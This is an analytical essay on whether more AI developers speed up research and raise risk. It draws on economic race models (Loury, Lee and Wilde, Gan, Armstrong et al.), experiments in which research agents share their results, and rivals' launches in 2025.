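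That would make sense if the diminishing returns came from the difficulty of managing a large organisation. But they may also come from the subject itself. If only so many good ideas are within reach, developers will tend to find the same ones first, and the square root applies to the whole field. The four developers together then produce new knowledge at a rate of 1, the same as the pooled project, and half of their combined discoveries are repeats. Each developer finds 0.5 itself, and its rivals have only another 0.5 that it lacks, so its speed is 0.5(1 + *f*).

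| Share of others' results that each developer gets | Speed if returns diminish inside each developer | Speed if returns diminish across the field |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One third | 1 | 0.67 |
| Half | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| All | 2 | 1 |

In the second case, the four developers match the pooled project's speed only if they share everything, and are slower otherwise. Between the two cases, the result depends on how often the developers repeat one another's discoveries. With full sharing, the four are faster than the pooled project if fewer than half of their discoveries are repeats.

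Even in the first case, the pooled project could also run at speed 2 by splitting itself into four teams that share everything. Separate developers therefore have an advantage only if something prevents a single organisation from doing this, such as managers who won't fund an approach they think is wrong.

### What the economic estimates can settle

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the overall return to research is about 1. This return is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a given capability needs less training compute, divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take both efficiency and effort to be tripling every year. They give no figure for how much research AI developers duplicate.

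In the standard equation this return equals λ/(1 − φ), where λ measures how much is gained from more research effort at the same time and φ measures how much past discoveries help or hinder new ones. The exponent that matters for division is λ, which is 1/2 in the square-root model. A return of 1 fits both λ = 1/2 with φ = 1/2 and λ = 1 with φ = 0, so the estimate doesn't show which pair is correct. Working in parallel carries a heavy penalty under the first pair but none under the second, in which case full sharing would give a divided field exactly the pooled speed.

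Even if we knew λ, we would not know whether the penalty applies to each developer separately or to the field as a whole. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the equation separately for each company, so the penalty applies within the company and rivals' research has no effect on it. Cunningham and colleagues say that their model can describe either a whole economy or one firm. Both choices are reasonable for the questions these economists were asking, but here the choice determines whether the speed is 2 or 1.

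Whitfill and Wu mainly asked whether researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. They fitted two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and got opposite answers. Researchers and compute easily replace each other in the first model, which uses raw compute, but not at all in the second, which uses the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its best AI model.

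If everything is divided equally, the first model adds little, because each developer has a quarter of the chips and a quarter of the researchers, so the ratio between them is unchanged. In the second model, the size of the final training run matters, because experiments are measured by dividing research compute by training compute. A small developer that trains a proportionally smaller final AI can run as many experiments near that AI's size as the pooled project can run near the size of its own. A small developer that trains a full-size AI has a ratio of 15 to 10 in the earlier example, compared with 90 to 10 for the pooled project. If the second model is right, hiring better researchers won't make up for having fewer experiments.

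These results are based on 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, which they call their coarsest input. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments used nine times as much compute as its final training runs in 2024. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research, but a gap that large is a reason not to rely on either model.

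Some evidence suggests that progress depends on large runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite work that found algorithms for the first stage of training improving 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. If the best new methods work only in very large runs, a field that divides its compute among many small developers can't use them, even if the developers share code. But Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more compute every year, and would have looked for different methods if compute had been scarce. In that case, a field of small developers might find good methods for small runs.

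### Evidence from automated research

Researchers can split up AI research agents, reconnect them and run them again, which nobody can do with rival companies. But the agents in these experiments work on narrow problems, and those built on one model probably think more alike than the staff of different companies, so they may duplicate more of each other's work.

In *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025), three automated labs that could read one another's papers tried to raise a small model's score on 500 mathematics problems. They reached 76.2 per cent after seven papers, while a single lab needed 23. The seven papers seem to be per lab, which would make about 21 in total, nearly as many as the single lab wrote.

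This result seems to support the optimistic case. If speed grew with the square root of the whole field's resources, tripling them would raise speed only 1.7 times, but here it rose more than threefold. However, that speedup was measured at one milestone in one run. By the end, the three labs' best method scored 79.8 per cent, after 120 papers and $280, while the single lab's had reached 78.2 per cent after 40 papers and $92. Schmidgall and Moor also didn't test a single lab with three times the budget, which might have done just as well.

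Access to earlier results mattered even for a single lab, whose score stalled at about 73.8 per cent when it could not read its own previous papers.

Gao and colleagues came closer to the fixed-resources question because they kept total compute the same while changing how the agents worked together. In one version, each agent worked alone without seeing the others' results. In another, the agents shared everything but stayed in teams set at the start. In the full version, they shared everything and could reorganise their teams as results came in.

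| Task | Agents alone | Shared results, fixed teams | Shared results, changing teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether drugs block a heart channel (higher is better) | 0.853 | 0.807 | 0.867 |
| Predicting communication between cells (higher is better) | 0.435 | 0.628 | 0.924 |
| Predicting how drugs bind to blood proteins (higher is better) | 0.784 | 0.811 | 0.873 |
| Training a small language model (lower is better) | 0.9833 | 0.9833 | 0.9777 |

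The full version did best on all four tasks. But with fixed teams, sharing didn't improve results on the language model and did worse than isolation on the heart-channel task. Separate companies that publish everything are more like the fixed teams than the changing ones. They can read about a rival's promising direction, but nobody can move staff from one company to another to work on it. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a pooled project has an advantage that openness alone doesn't give separate developers.

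Sharing results doesn't always prevent duplicated work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a run in which four coding agents shared a log of their attempts. Within 13 minutes, two of them had each built the same two features. In the first case, one agent had read the log only at the start of its session, before the other had submitted anything. In the second, one agent had noted that it was taking the job, but the other didn't see the note. The agents could see what others had finished, but they couldn't reliably see what others were about to try. Rival companies usually know even less about one another's plans.

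Isolation also doesn't guarantee variety. *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025) compared agents that searched cancer data independently with agents that shared a memory. Almost half of the independent agents' findings overlapped substantially, and these agents drifted towards the same few genes over time. The connected agents explored more widely and had no duplicates among their top 25 findings. If all the independent agents' matches came in pairs, about a quarter of their work would be wasted, because one finding in each pair is still new. That is less than the half at which dividing the work stops being worthwhile in the four-developer model, but the overlap undermines the idea that separate developers will naturally spread out over different approaches.

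The agent experiments are fairly good evidence that dividing research without sharing is wasteful. They are much weaker evidence that dividing it with sharing beats a well-run single project, because the shared system in each experiment could equally represent one organisation with several teams.

### Openness and the incentive to invest

A rule that forces developers to publish their research could speed AI up or slow it down, according to Bostrom's 2017 paper on openness. It would reduce duplicated effort and spare developers from negotiating over one another's patents. But a company that can't keep an idea to itself earns less from it and so has less reason to pay for the research, which means total resources can no longer be treated as fixed.

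Companies would still have some reasons to invest in research. Copying takes time, so an inventor has a head start even when it publishes everything. A company needs its own researchers to understand what others publish. An invention may also make something the company owns more valuable, as when a mining company invents a technique for reaching ore it already owns. Many of the best researchers want to publish to show other employers how good they are, which gives companies that want to hire them a reason to be open.

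In the pessimistic version of the four-developer model, going from no sharing to full sharing doubles each developer's speed, from 0.5 to 1. Speed rises with the square root of compute, so budgets would have to fall by roughly three quarters to cancel that gain.

If only one developer is more open than its commercial interest requires, its rivals can still earn money from their own secrets. Bostrom thought this would plausibly speed up progress, especially if the developer published theory or better research methods rather than a product that competes with its rivals. He noted an exception in one economic model, where free research displaces so much commercial research that growth falls. Overall, he expected small increases in openness to have at most a modest effect on speed. When he wrote, most leading AI developers already published much of their work, so moving to full openness was a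 smaller change than moving there from total secrecy, as in the model.

Openness also changes how much a developer gains from being larger. Bostrom argued that if every developer has to make all the discoveries itself, a developer's chance of finishing first rises more than in proportion to its size. If developers share their discoveries and whoever supplies the last missing idea wins, the chance rises only about in proportion. The larger advantage in the first case is compatible with research speed growing only as the square root of compute. A developer with four times its rival's compute is then only twice as fast, but in a long project where neither can use the other's work, the faster one will nearly always finish first.

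## How the number of rivals changes the speed each one chooses

The number of developers may affect the total amount of research as well as how it is divided, because each developer decides how much effort to put in, and that may depend on how many rivals it has. Economists have studied this decision since the 1970s through patent races, in which several firms look for the same invention and the first to find it wins the patent.

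### Patent races

In the simplest patent race, each firm makes the discovery by chance at a steady rate, *h*. A firm with a rate of 0.1 a year has roughly a 10 per cent chance of success in any year and would wait ten years on average if it searched alone. If *N* such firms search independently, their rates add up to *Nh*, and the expected wait until one of them succeeds is 1/(*Nh*). That wait is three years and four months with three firms, and two and a half years with four.

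In this example, discovery comes sooner only because more people are looking, not because any of them is hurrying. Racing would mean that *h* rises with *N*, and economists have disagreed about whether that happens.

*Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury 1979) assumes that each firm pays for its research once, at the start. A larger payment buys a higher discovery rate *h*, with diminishing returns. An extra rival makes each firm less likely to win without lowering the price of research, so the last dollar is no longer worth spending and each firm invests less. Discovery still comes sooner, because the new firm adds more to the combined discovery rate than the other firms' cuts take away.

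A year later, Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation* (they reused his title), changed one assumption and got the opposite answer. Their firms pay as they go and stop paying as soon as anyone succeeds. If a firm spends *x* a year, its rivals' rates add up to *a*, and the interest rate is *r*, its expected profit before any fixed entry cost is

(prize × *h* − *x*) / (*a* + *h* + *r*).

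This is also the value of still being in the race. A firm that wins today gains the prize but gives up its place in the race, so its net gain is the prize minus the value of that place. More rivals make the place less valuable, which increases the net gain from winning today, so each firm spends more.

The two cases look like this for a prize worth 100, if we ignore interest and let *h* rise with the square root of spending. (The constants are chosen to give three firms the same speed in both.)

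| Firms | Single payment: each firm invests | Expected wait | Pay as you go: each firm spends per year | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 4.7 years | 2.8 | 6.0 years |
| 3 | 11.1 | 3.3 years | 4.0 | 3.3 years |
| 4 | 9.4 | 2.7 years | 4.6 | 2.3 years |
| 10 | 4.5 | 1.6 years | 5.6 | 0.8 years |

AI developers have both kinds of cost. They pay for a data centre largely in advance, but they can stop paying salaries, electricity bills and rent on other people's chips. A developer that loses the race can still use its data centre to serve customers or lease it to the winner, so it loses less of its money than in Loury's model. That probably puts AI somewhat closer to Lee and Wilde's model. Sah and Stiglitz took a middle position in *The Invariance of R&D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, arguing that the number of firms may make no difference to research.

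A bigger problem with applying this to AI is that a patent race ends, whereas AI developers that lose first place keep competing. They are competing for something closer to a stream of temporary advantages.

Philippe Aghion and colleagues studied that kind of competition in *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005). When firms are evenly matched, tougher competition makes them innovate more, because each wants to escape a rival that is reducing its profits. When one firm is far behind, tougher competition can discourage it, because catching up would only earn it a share of a market with thin profits. As competition grows from a low level, the first effect tends to be larger initially and the second later, so innovation rises and then falls. They found this pattern in the patents of British firms.

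The curve is based on profit margins rather than the number of firms, so it can't be used to tell whether three AI developers or six would innovate the most. It suggests that a new rival matters more to developers that are nearly level. By public measures, the leading developers were within about four months of each other in 2026. That would put them on the part of the curve where competition speeds up innovation, unless falling prices have already left little to gain from taking the next lead.

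Rivals can also give a firm a reason to wait. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a firm that is unsure whether a technology is safe may hold back to learn from what happens to a rival that goes first. But firms in the model may deploy prematurely when being first brings a large advantage, and this becomes more likely as their technologies become more alike. None of the patent-race models includes the danger of deploying an unsafe technology. A drug company that loses a patent race loses money, but a developer that wins an AI race carelessly might ruin its rivals as well as itself.

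### Gan's model of labs that share a danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan considers the prize and the shared danger together. The paper follows several labs through a takeoff that starts when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab has its own chips, and its stock of them doubles every six months. It chooses what share to put into capability research and keeps to that share throughout. Safety research gets 5 per cent and customers get the rest. Research speed rises with the square root of the chips used, and AI itself makes research ten times as productive by the end as it was at the start. A lab that puts half its chips into research gets through the takeoff in 18 months. For any other research share *x*, in per cent, the length *T* in months follows from

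2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2^1.5 − 1).

At a research share of 25 per cent, *T* is 22.1. Halving the share delays a lab by only four months, partly because of the square root and partly because a slower lab has more chips when it reaches the later stages.

The danger is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control, which would wipe out every lab's business. Some of the risk comes from having a powerful system in use, and it builds up each month. The rest comes from training systems whose properties nobody yet knows. A year of safety research at the usual rate reduces both kinds of risk at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what they would have been. A lab that goes slower therefore spends more months exposed at each level, but it knows more when it gets there.

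Gan calls the net benefit of one more month of delay the value of a month, *V*. It is how much that month lowers the total hazard, which is the monthly chance of catastrophe added up over the takeoff. When every lab puts half its chips into research, *V* is 8.3 per cent. *V* is lower at slower speeds because the labs have already removed most of the danger.

Each lab that survives owns a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much. Each month's head start over a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against that rival by about 1.08, and a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5. A lab that arrives a year before two rivals who arrive together would win the prize 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three arrived together.

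Now suppose that one of three racing labs considers arriving a month earlier. It gains 0.25 per cent because money now is worth more than money later. It also gains 2.5 per cent from its better odds of the prize. Against this 2.75 per cent it sets the extra danger, but since the other two labs haven't moved, the total hazard rises by only a third of *V*. The lab keeps speeding up until a third of *V* equals 2.75 per cent, which means until *V* reaches 8.25 per cent. For any number of labs, the condition is

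*V* = *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25 per cent), κ is the reward for arriving a month earlier (0.075), and π is the prize's share of everything the surviving labs would own, which is 3/(3 + *N*). Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes at least that much hazard.

| Labs | π | *Nr* | κ(*N* − 1)π | Hurdle per month | Research share | Takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
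|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50% | 4.50% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75% | 7.50% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 1.00% | 9.64% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | | | | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Adding a fifth lab changes neither the takeoff length nor the risk, because with four labs, each one already puts everything except the 5 per cent for safety into research. Going from three labs to four nearly doubles each lab's effort but shortens the takeoff by only 3.4 months.

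The last row shows what the labs would choose if they had to pick one research share for everybody. The prize would then give them no reason to hurry, because one of them would win it whatever the pace, and they would take into account the danger to all their businesses. Even at a research share of 0.06 per cent, research grows because the chips keep doubling. After 69 months a lab has almost 3,000 times as many chips as it began with, and 0.06 per cent of those is more than a racing lab's whole research effort at the start. If the labs may delay by no more than a year, the best common share is 7.7 per cent, and the takeoff lasts 30 months with a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

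The racing labs differ from the common rule because they compete for the prize and because each ignores the danger it creates for the others. Each force multiplies the effect of the other, so there is no single correct way to divide the difference in risk between them. Removing the contest alone cuts the research share from 50 to 0.33 per cent, which removes 91 per cent of the difference in risk. If labs first start to count all the danger their own research adds, the share drops to 3.1 per cent with the contest still running, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 per cent of the difference.

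### Open publication and restraint by one lab

In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish every capability finding slow down to the pace of the common rule, because none of them can get ahead. Each lab's research also moves all the labs forward equally, so every lab, including the one that did the research, faces all of the added hazard and gets all of the time saved.

This result differs from that of the square-root model, in which sharing made four developers faster. That model held their effort fixed, whereas Gan's labs choose theirs. He also assumes that shared research advances at the rate of the labs' average effort, so three labs that share findings move no faster than one. Without that assumption, each lab would do less research, but the pace he predicts would be the same, because each lab would still want the shared frontier to move at the speed where *V* equals *r*.

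Full and immediate publication is a demanding condition, though. A lab that publishes four months late has a four-month head start, which brings back part of the contest, as does any research that labs keep private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would see the published findings too. And the labs have to want to slow down. Those in Gan's model do, because they believe that going at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of ruin. Developers who think the danger is small would have little reason to go slowly, even if openness removed their reason to race one another.

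Restraint achieves much less when only one of the three labs drops to 0.06 per cent and the other two do whatever suits them.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | If the limit bound all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all racing) | 50% | 75% | |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

The rivals slow down because a lab that has practically stopped competing no longer threatens their share of the prize. But at a research share of 35 per cent, Gan's arrival formula still puts their takeoff at about 20 months, only two months longer than before. The restrained lab gives up nearly all its chances of winning and achieves 27 per cent of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring.

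Whether rivals slow down when one lab does depends on how many labs there are. If one lab slows down slightly, the others do the same only if the prize divided by *B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), and they speed up if it is smaller. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down a little too. With three it is 3, which is the ratio Gan assumes, so the others don't respond to small changes. With four it is 8, so at the same ratio the others would speed up. This is one of the clearer reasons to expect two developers to find it easier to slow down than four, though it depends on the particular formula Gan uses for the prize.

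Labs also respond to better safety by speeding up. When safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if labs kept their old pace. Instead, they raise their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, and the risk falls only to 66 per cent.

### How far the assumptions carry the result

The 18-month takeoff in the three-lab case is an input to the model. Gan took it, along with the three labs and the 75 per cent risk, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing labs put half their chips into research, then looked for the value of κ that would make them do so. We therefore can't use the model to predict how fast three labs would go, only to see how changing an input affects the pace. Some of these effects are large.

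The length of the takeoff matters most here. If κ stays at 0.075 and a takeoff at 50 per cent research would last 36 months instead of 18, three labs choose 33 per cent and take 39 months. If that takeoff would last 9 or 12 months, they choose 95 per cent. Each month at a given level of capability is more dangerous in a short takeoff, so moving quickly avoids more exposure and delay is worth less. By this account, rivals put less pressure on one another to speed up in a gradual takeoff than in a fast one.

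Much also depends on how dangerous the labs think the takeoff is. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, *V* at the racing pace falls from 8.3 to 1.7 per cent a month, and a much weaker contest is enough to explain the same speed. Below about 11.8 per cent, impatience and indifference to other labs' losses would take them past a 50 per cent research share without any contest. Gan mentions surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the chance of catastrophe are between 5 and 10 per cent. Those estimates aren't specifically about a takeoff at full speed, where the risk should be higher. Still, a developer whose leaders think the risk is that low might race even without rivals, in which case the number of rivals would explain little about its speed.

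Each of Gan's labs brings its own chips, so adding a lab doesn't reduce the others' resources. If six labs instead divided the chips of the original three, each would have half as many. Even if each devoted the maximum 95 per cent of its chips to research, it would have slightly less research compute than one of the three had at 50 per cent. The arrival formula gives 18.3 months for these six labs. Unless they learned from one another, they would be no faster than three labs that kept 45 per cent of their chips for customers.

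The claim that labs race harder as their number grows depends on a less obvious assumption, that at the same research share, the industry as a whole is equally dangerous with two labs or with five. Each lab's own share of the danger therefore shrinks as others join, which gives it less reason to hold back. Gan also works out the alternative, in which each lab adds a fixed amount of danger however many there are. With his other numbers, the hurdles are as follows:

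| Labs | Hurdle if total danger is fixed | Hurdle if danger per lab is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 7.5% |

In the last column, a fourth lab makes each of the others go slightly slower. With many rivals, a lab has a small chance of the prize, and a month's head start adds less to it. A fixed amount of risk per lab seems the more natural assumption for a newcomer that builds its own data centre and trains its own systems, since that is one more place where something can go wrong. The total risk still rises with each added lab in all the cases Gan computed, because there are more of them. But whether a fourth lab cuts the takeoff from 18 months to 14.6 or lengthens it slightly depends on this assumption about risk, which has nothing to do with how labs compete.

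Finally, the labs in Gan's model earn nothing from customers during the takeoff, so they lose no income by putting 95 per cent of their chips into research. A real developer would lose the income it needs to buy more chips. Gan's four labs therefore probably race harder than real ones would, and the step from three labs to four is probably smaller than it appears in his table.

### When the resources are fixed

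Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, hold the industry's total resources constant and divide them among more firms. Each firm splits its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. They find that with more firms, a larger share of the industry's resources goes to speed, and artificial general intelligence arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

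A toy version shows why the division might work this way. Suppose a firm's chance of winning is its share of all the resources spent on speed, and its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins is the fraction of its own resources that it spends on safety. Suppose also that it cares only about winning safely. A firm with one rival accounts for half the total spending on speed, so when it spends more, the total also rises substantially and its share grows much less than in proportion. A firm with nine rivals accounts for only a tenth of the total, so its share grows almost in proportion to its spending. In equilibrium each firm spends (*N* − 1)/(2*N* − 1) of its resources on speed, where *N* is the number of firms. That is 33 per cent for two firms, 40 per cent for three and 43 per cent for four, and it never exceeds half.

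From a pool of 100 units, two firms devote a total of 33 to speed, and four firms devote 43. If discovery is a matter of chance and the firms' rates add up, as in a patent race, four firms get there sooner. But each of the four has fewer than 11 units on speed, while each of the two has almost 17. If progress depends on how far one developer can get with its own chips, as in Gan's model, the four are slower, even though each devotes a larger share of its resources to speed. The result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* is about total speed, which determines the arrival date only to the extent that separate efforts add up. The evidence on automated research suggests that they add up fairly well when developers share their results and badly when they don't.

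Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm expects to benefit from achieving artificial general intelligence only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the race is so dangerous that the expected value is negative, yet the firms continue. Dziuda explains why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work: a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. A firm in this position won't drop out even if it concludes that the race is a bad idea, which may help explain why some executives warn about AI while they build it.

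Giving every firm more resources always brings the arrival date forward. It also makes the race safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, and riskier when it is above. Restraint by one firm looks more promising in this model than in Gan's. If a firm can credibly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone may end up better off. In Gan's model, rivals also slow down when the restraint is drastic, but not enough to offset the other effects.

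Both models assume that firms choose their speed by weighing a shared catastrophe against a prize, so neither is evidence that real developers behave this way. The models differ in what they assume an extra firm adds, but in both, competition for the prize gives firms a reason to go faster. Only observing real developers can show whether they respond to that incentive, and by how much.

### Launches by rivals and what followed

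The best-known example came from OpenAI in December 2025. Google had released Gemini 3 on 18 November to very good reviews. About two weeks later, according to press reports, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told staff that the company was in a "code red" and would delay work on advertising and on agents for shopping and health to prioritize improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December.

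This was very probably a reaction to a rival, but it is less clear what it accelerated. Training a frontier model takes longer than ten days, so most of the work on GPT-5.2 must have come before the memo, and perhaps before Gemini 3. The memo was largely about making ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal for existing users. In Gan's terms, that is effort directed at customers rather than capability research, and moving staff from advertising to the product does not necessarily bring a takeoff closer.

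Google had declared a "code red" of its own three years earlier, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In February 2023 it announced its chatbot Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA, a language model Google had first shown in 2021. Competition led Google to release an existing system sooner, and may have considerably affected how much testing that system received, but it didn't change what Google was able to build.

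Investment is a better measure of development, because chips and data centres determine what a company can train later. But it is hard to tell whether one company's spending is a response to a rival. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and surprisingly capable reasoning model. The next day OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. On 24 January Meta said that it would invest $60 to $65 billion that year, far more than the year before. The timing alone doesn't establish that Meta was responding to DeepSeek or OpenAI, because companies don't usually settle budgets of that size in four days, and Meta had announced in December that it was building a huge data centre in Louisiana.

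Coincidences like this are almost unavoidable. Because a new top model comes out about every seven weeks, nearly every quarterly budget announcement will come shortly after some rival's launch, even if every company ignores its rivals.

Developers' spending can also rise together for reasons other than competition. Stronger demand for AI, better chips or more generous investors would lead even a company with no rivals to spend more. A rival's launch can have the same effect by providing information. When Google shows that a larger training run still produces a much better model, OpenAI learns that its own next run is likely to be worth the money. OpenAI might then spend more even if Google promised never to sell the model, and the spending figures would look the same as if OpenAI feared losing customers.

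A rival's launch could change a developer's plans by showing that larger training runs are worth the investment, or by taking customers away. One way to tell these effects apart would be to compare developers that received the same news but had different amounts to lose. The first effect should lead every developer to revise its plans upwards. If the second matters more, the developers whose customers can most easily switch should react the most, and soonest. Outsiders would need to know what each company had planned before the launch, and companies rarely publish that.

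Leaders of AI companies say that rivals make them go faster. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with an exchange from January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so," and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that he would prefer it as well. Their answers are direct testimony about how fast they would go without competitive pressure. But this is a convenient belief for an executive because it blames rivals for his company's speed, and neither man gave anything up by saying it.

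The episodes make it quite likely that a close rival leads a company to bring releases forward and move staff around internally. They are much weaker evidence that rivals increase the total effort going into more capable AI, and they provide almost no evidence about the effect of the number of rivals. OpenAI had already competed with Google for years before the code red, which came after Google caught up in November 2025.

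## How the number of rivals changes the risks each one accepts

A developer can try to beat its rivals by skipping precautions as well as by putting in more effort. For instance, it might test a new system for two weeks instead of two months. The labs in Gan's model never do this, because each uses 5 per cent of its chips for safety research whatever the others do. An earlier model deals almost entirely with the choice to skip precautions.

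### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

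Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, which gives it a score of 0.2. It loses to a team with a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.1, which scores 0.4. The winner's AI has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

The number µ sets how much capability counts compared with recklessness. A team that drops every precaution always gains one point, which equals the full difference between the most and least capable possible teams when µ is 1, but only a quarter of that difference when µ is 4.

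The other important number is enmity, *e*. Each team values its own working AI at 1, a rival's at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium in three situations, which differ in what the teams know.

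**Nobody knows anyone's capability.** Teams may not even know their own, because a developer can know its exact budget and staff and still have no idea how hard the problem is. All teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth *s* to it, and a rival's victory is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The cost is a slightly more dangerous AI, which matters only if the team wins, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. The two are equal when

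*s* = µ/(*en*),

and if this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

The number of teams changes only how often a team bears the consequences of its own carelessness. A team with one rival wins half the time, so it bears them half the time. With nine rivals, it bears them a tenth of the time but gains just as much from skipping a precaution.

**Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability *x* wins if all its rivals are weaker. The same comparison of gain and cost now gives *se*(*n* − 1) = *x*(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is a straight line:

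*s* = *x*/*k*, where *k* = *e*(*n* − 1) + 1.

Weak teams therefore take the most risk, and teams with a capability of *k* or more take none. The most capable team still wins, because its extra capability always outweighs its extra caution.

**Everybody knows everything.** Let Δ be the capability gap between the best team and the runner-up, *s* the leader's safety level, and *e* the enmity between teams. To overtake, the runner-up must choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. Winning is then worth at most *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The runner-up won't try to overtake as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ is larger than *e*. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety level is only 0.4.

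Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives the chance of disaster:

| What teams know | Chance of disaster if µ is small | Chance of disaster if µ is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − µ/(*en*), for µ below *en* | 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)*k*), for µ below *k* | *k*^*n* / ((*n* + 1)µ^*n*) |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), for µ below *e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (µ − *e*)^(*n* + 1) / (*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*) |

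With an enmity of 0.5, the formulas give these figures:

| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

When µ is 1, a larger field is more dangerous whatever the teams know. In the first row, the risk is zero with two teams, 33 per cent with three and 50 per cent with four. The zero depends on the level of enmity chosen for the example. If each team considered a rival's success as bad as a disaster, the risk with two teams would be 50 per cent.

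In the last row, where capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends only on its lead over the second-best team. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6 whether it has one rival or nineteen. Adding teams raises the risk only because it tends to shrink that lead. The average lead is µ/(*n* + 1), which is a third of the range for two teams and a sixth for five.

### When more teams make the race safer

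One pair of figures in the table shows the risk falling as teams are added. If teams know only their own capability and µ is 4, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. Armstrong and colleagues explain that only teams with low capability take risks in this situation, and that a larger field is less likely to have a low-capability winner.

The capability a team needs to be completely safe rises with the number of teams. With two teams, the mark is 1.5, and the winner falls below it only if both teams do, which happens 14 per cent of the time. With five teams, the mark is 3, and all five fall below it 24 per cent of the time. The winner of the larger race therefore cuts corners more often, but it takes much smaller risks when it does, because the best of five teams is usually close to the mark. When the winner cuts corners, the average chance of disaster is one in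 three with two teams and one in six with five. The overall chance of disaster is therefore 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five.

For this enmity, five teams become safer than two once µ passes about 3.8. At a µ of 3, the risk is still 17 per cent with five teams and 8 per cent with two. The effect also depends on secrecy. With the same µ but public capabilities, going from two teams to five more than doubles the risk. AI developers in 2026 can compare their released models on dozens of tests, which puts them somewhere between the second and third situations, so the exception is a poor reason to want more developers.

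### One winner, one choice, equal enmity

In the model, only one team wins, and only its precautions affect the risk. In a gradual takeoff, however, several developers may well have dangerous systems in use at once. If five systems were each 95 per cent safe and failed independently, the chance that none of them failed would be 77 per cent. But a developer that comes second in such a takeoff can catch up with its next system, so it loses less by being careful than a team that has one chance to win everything.

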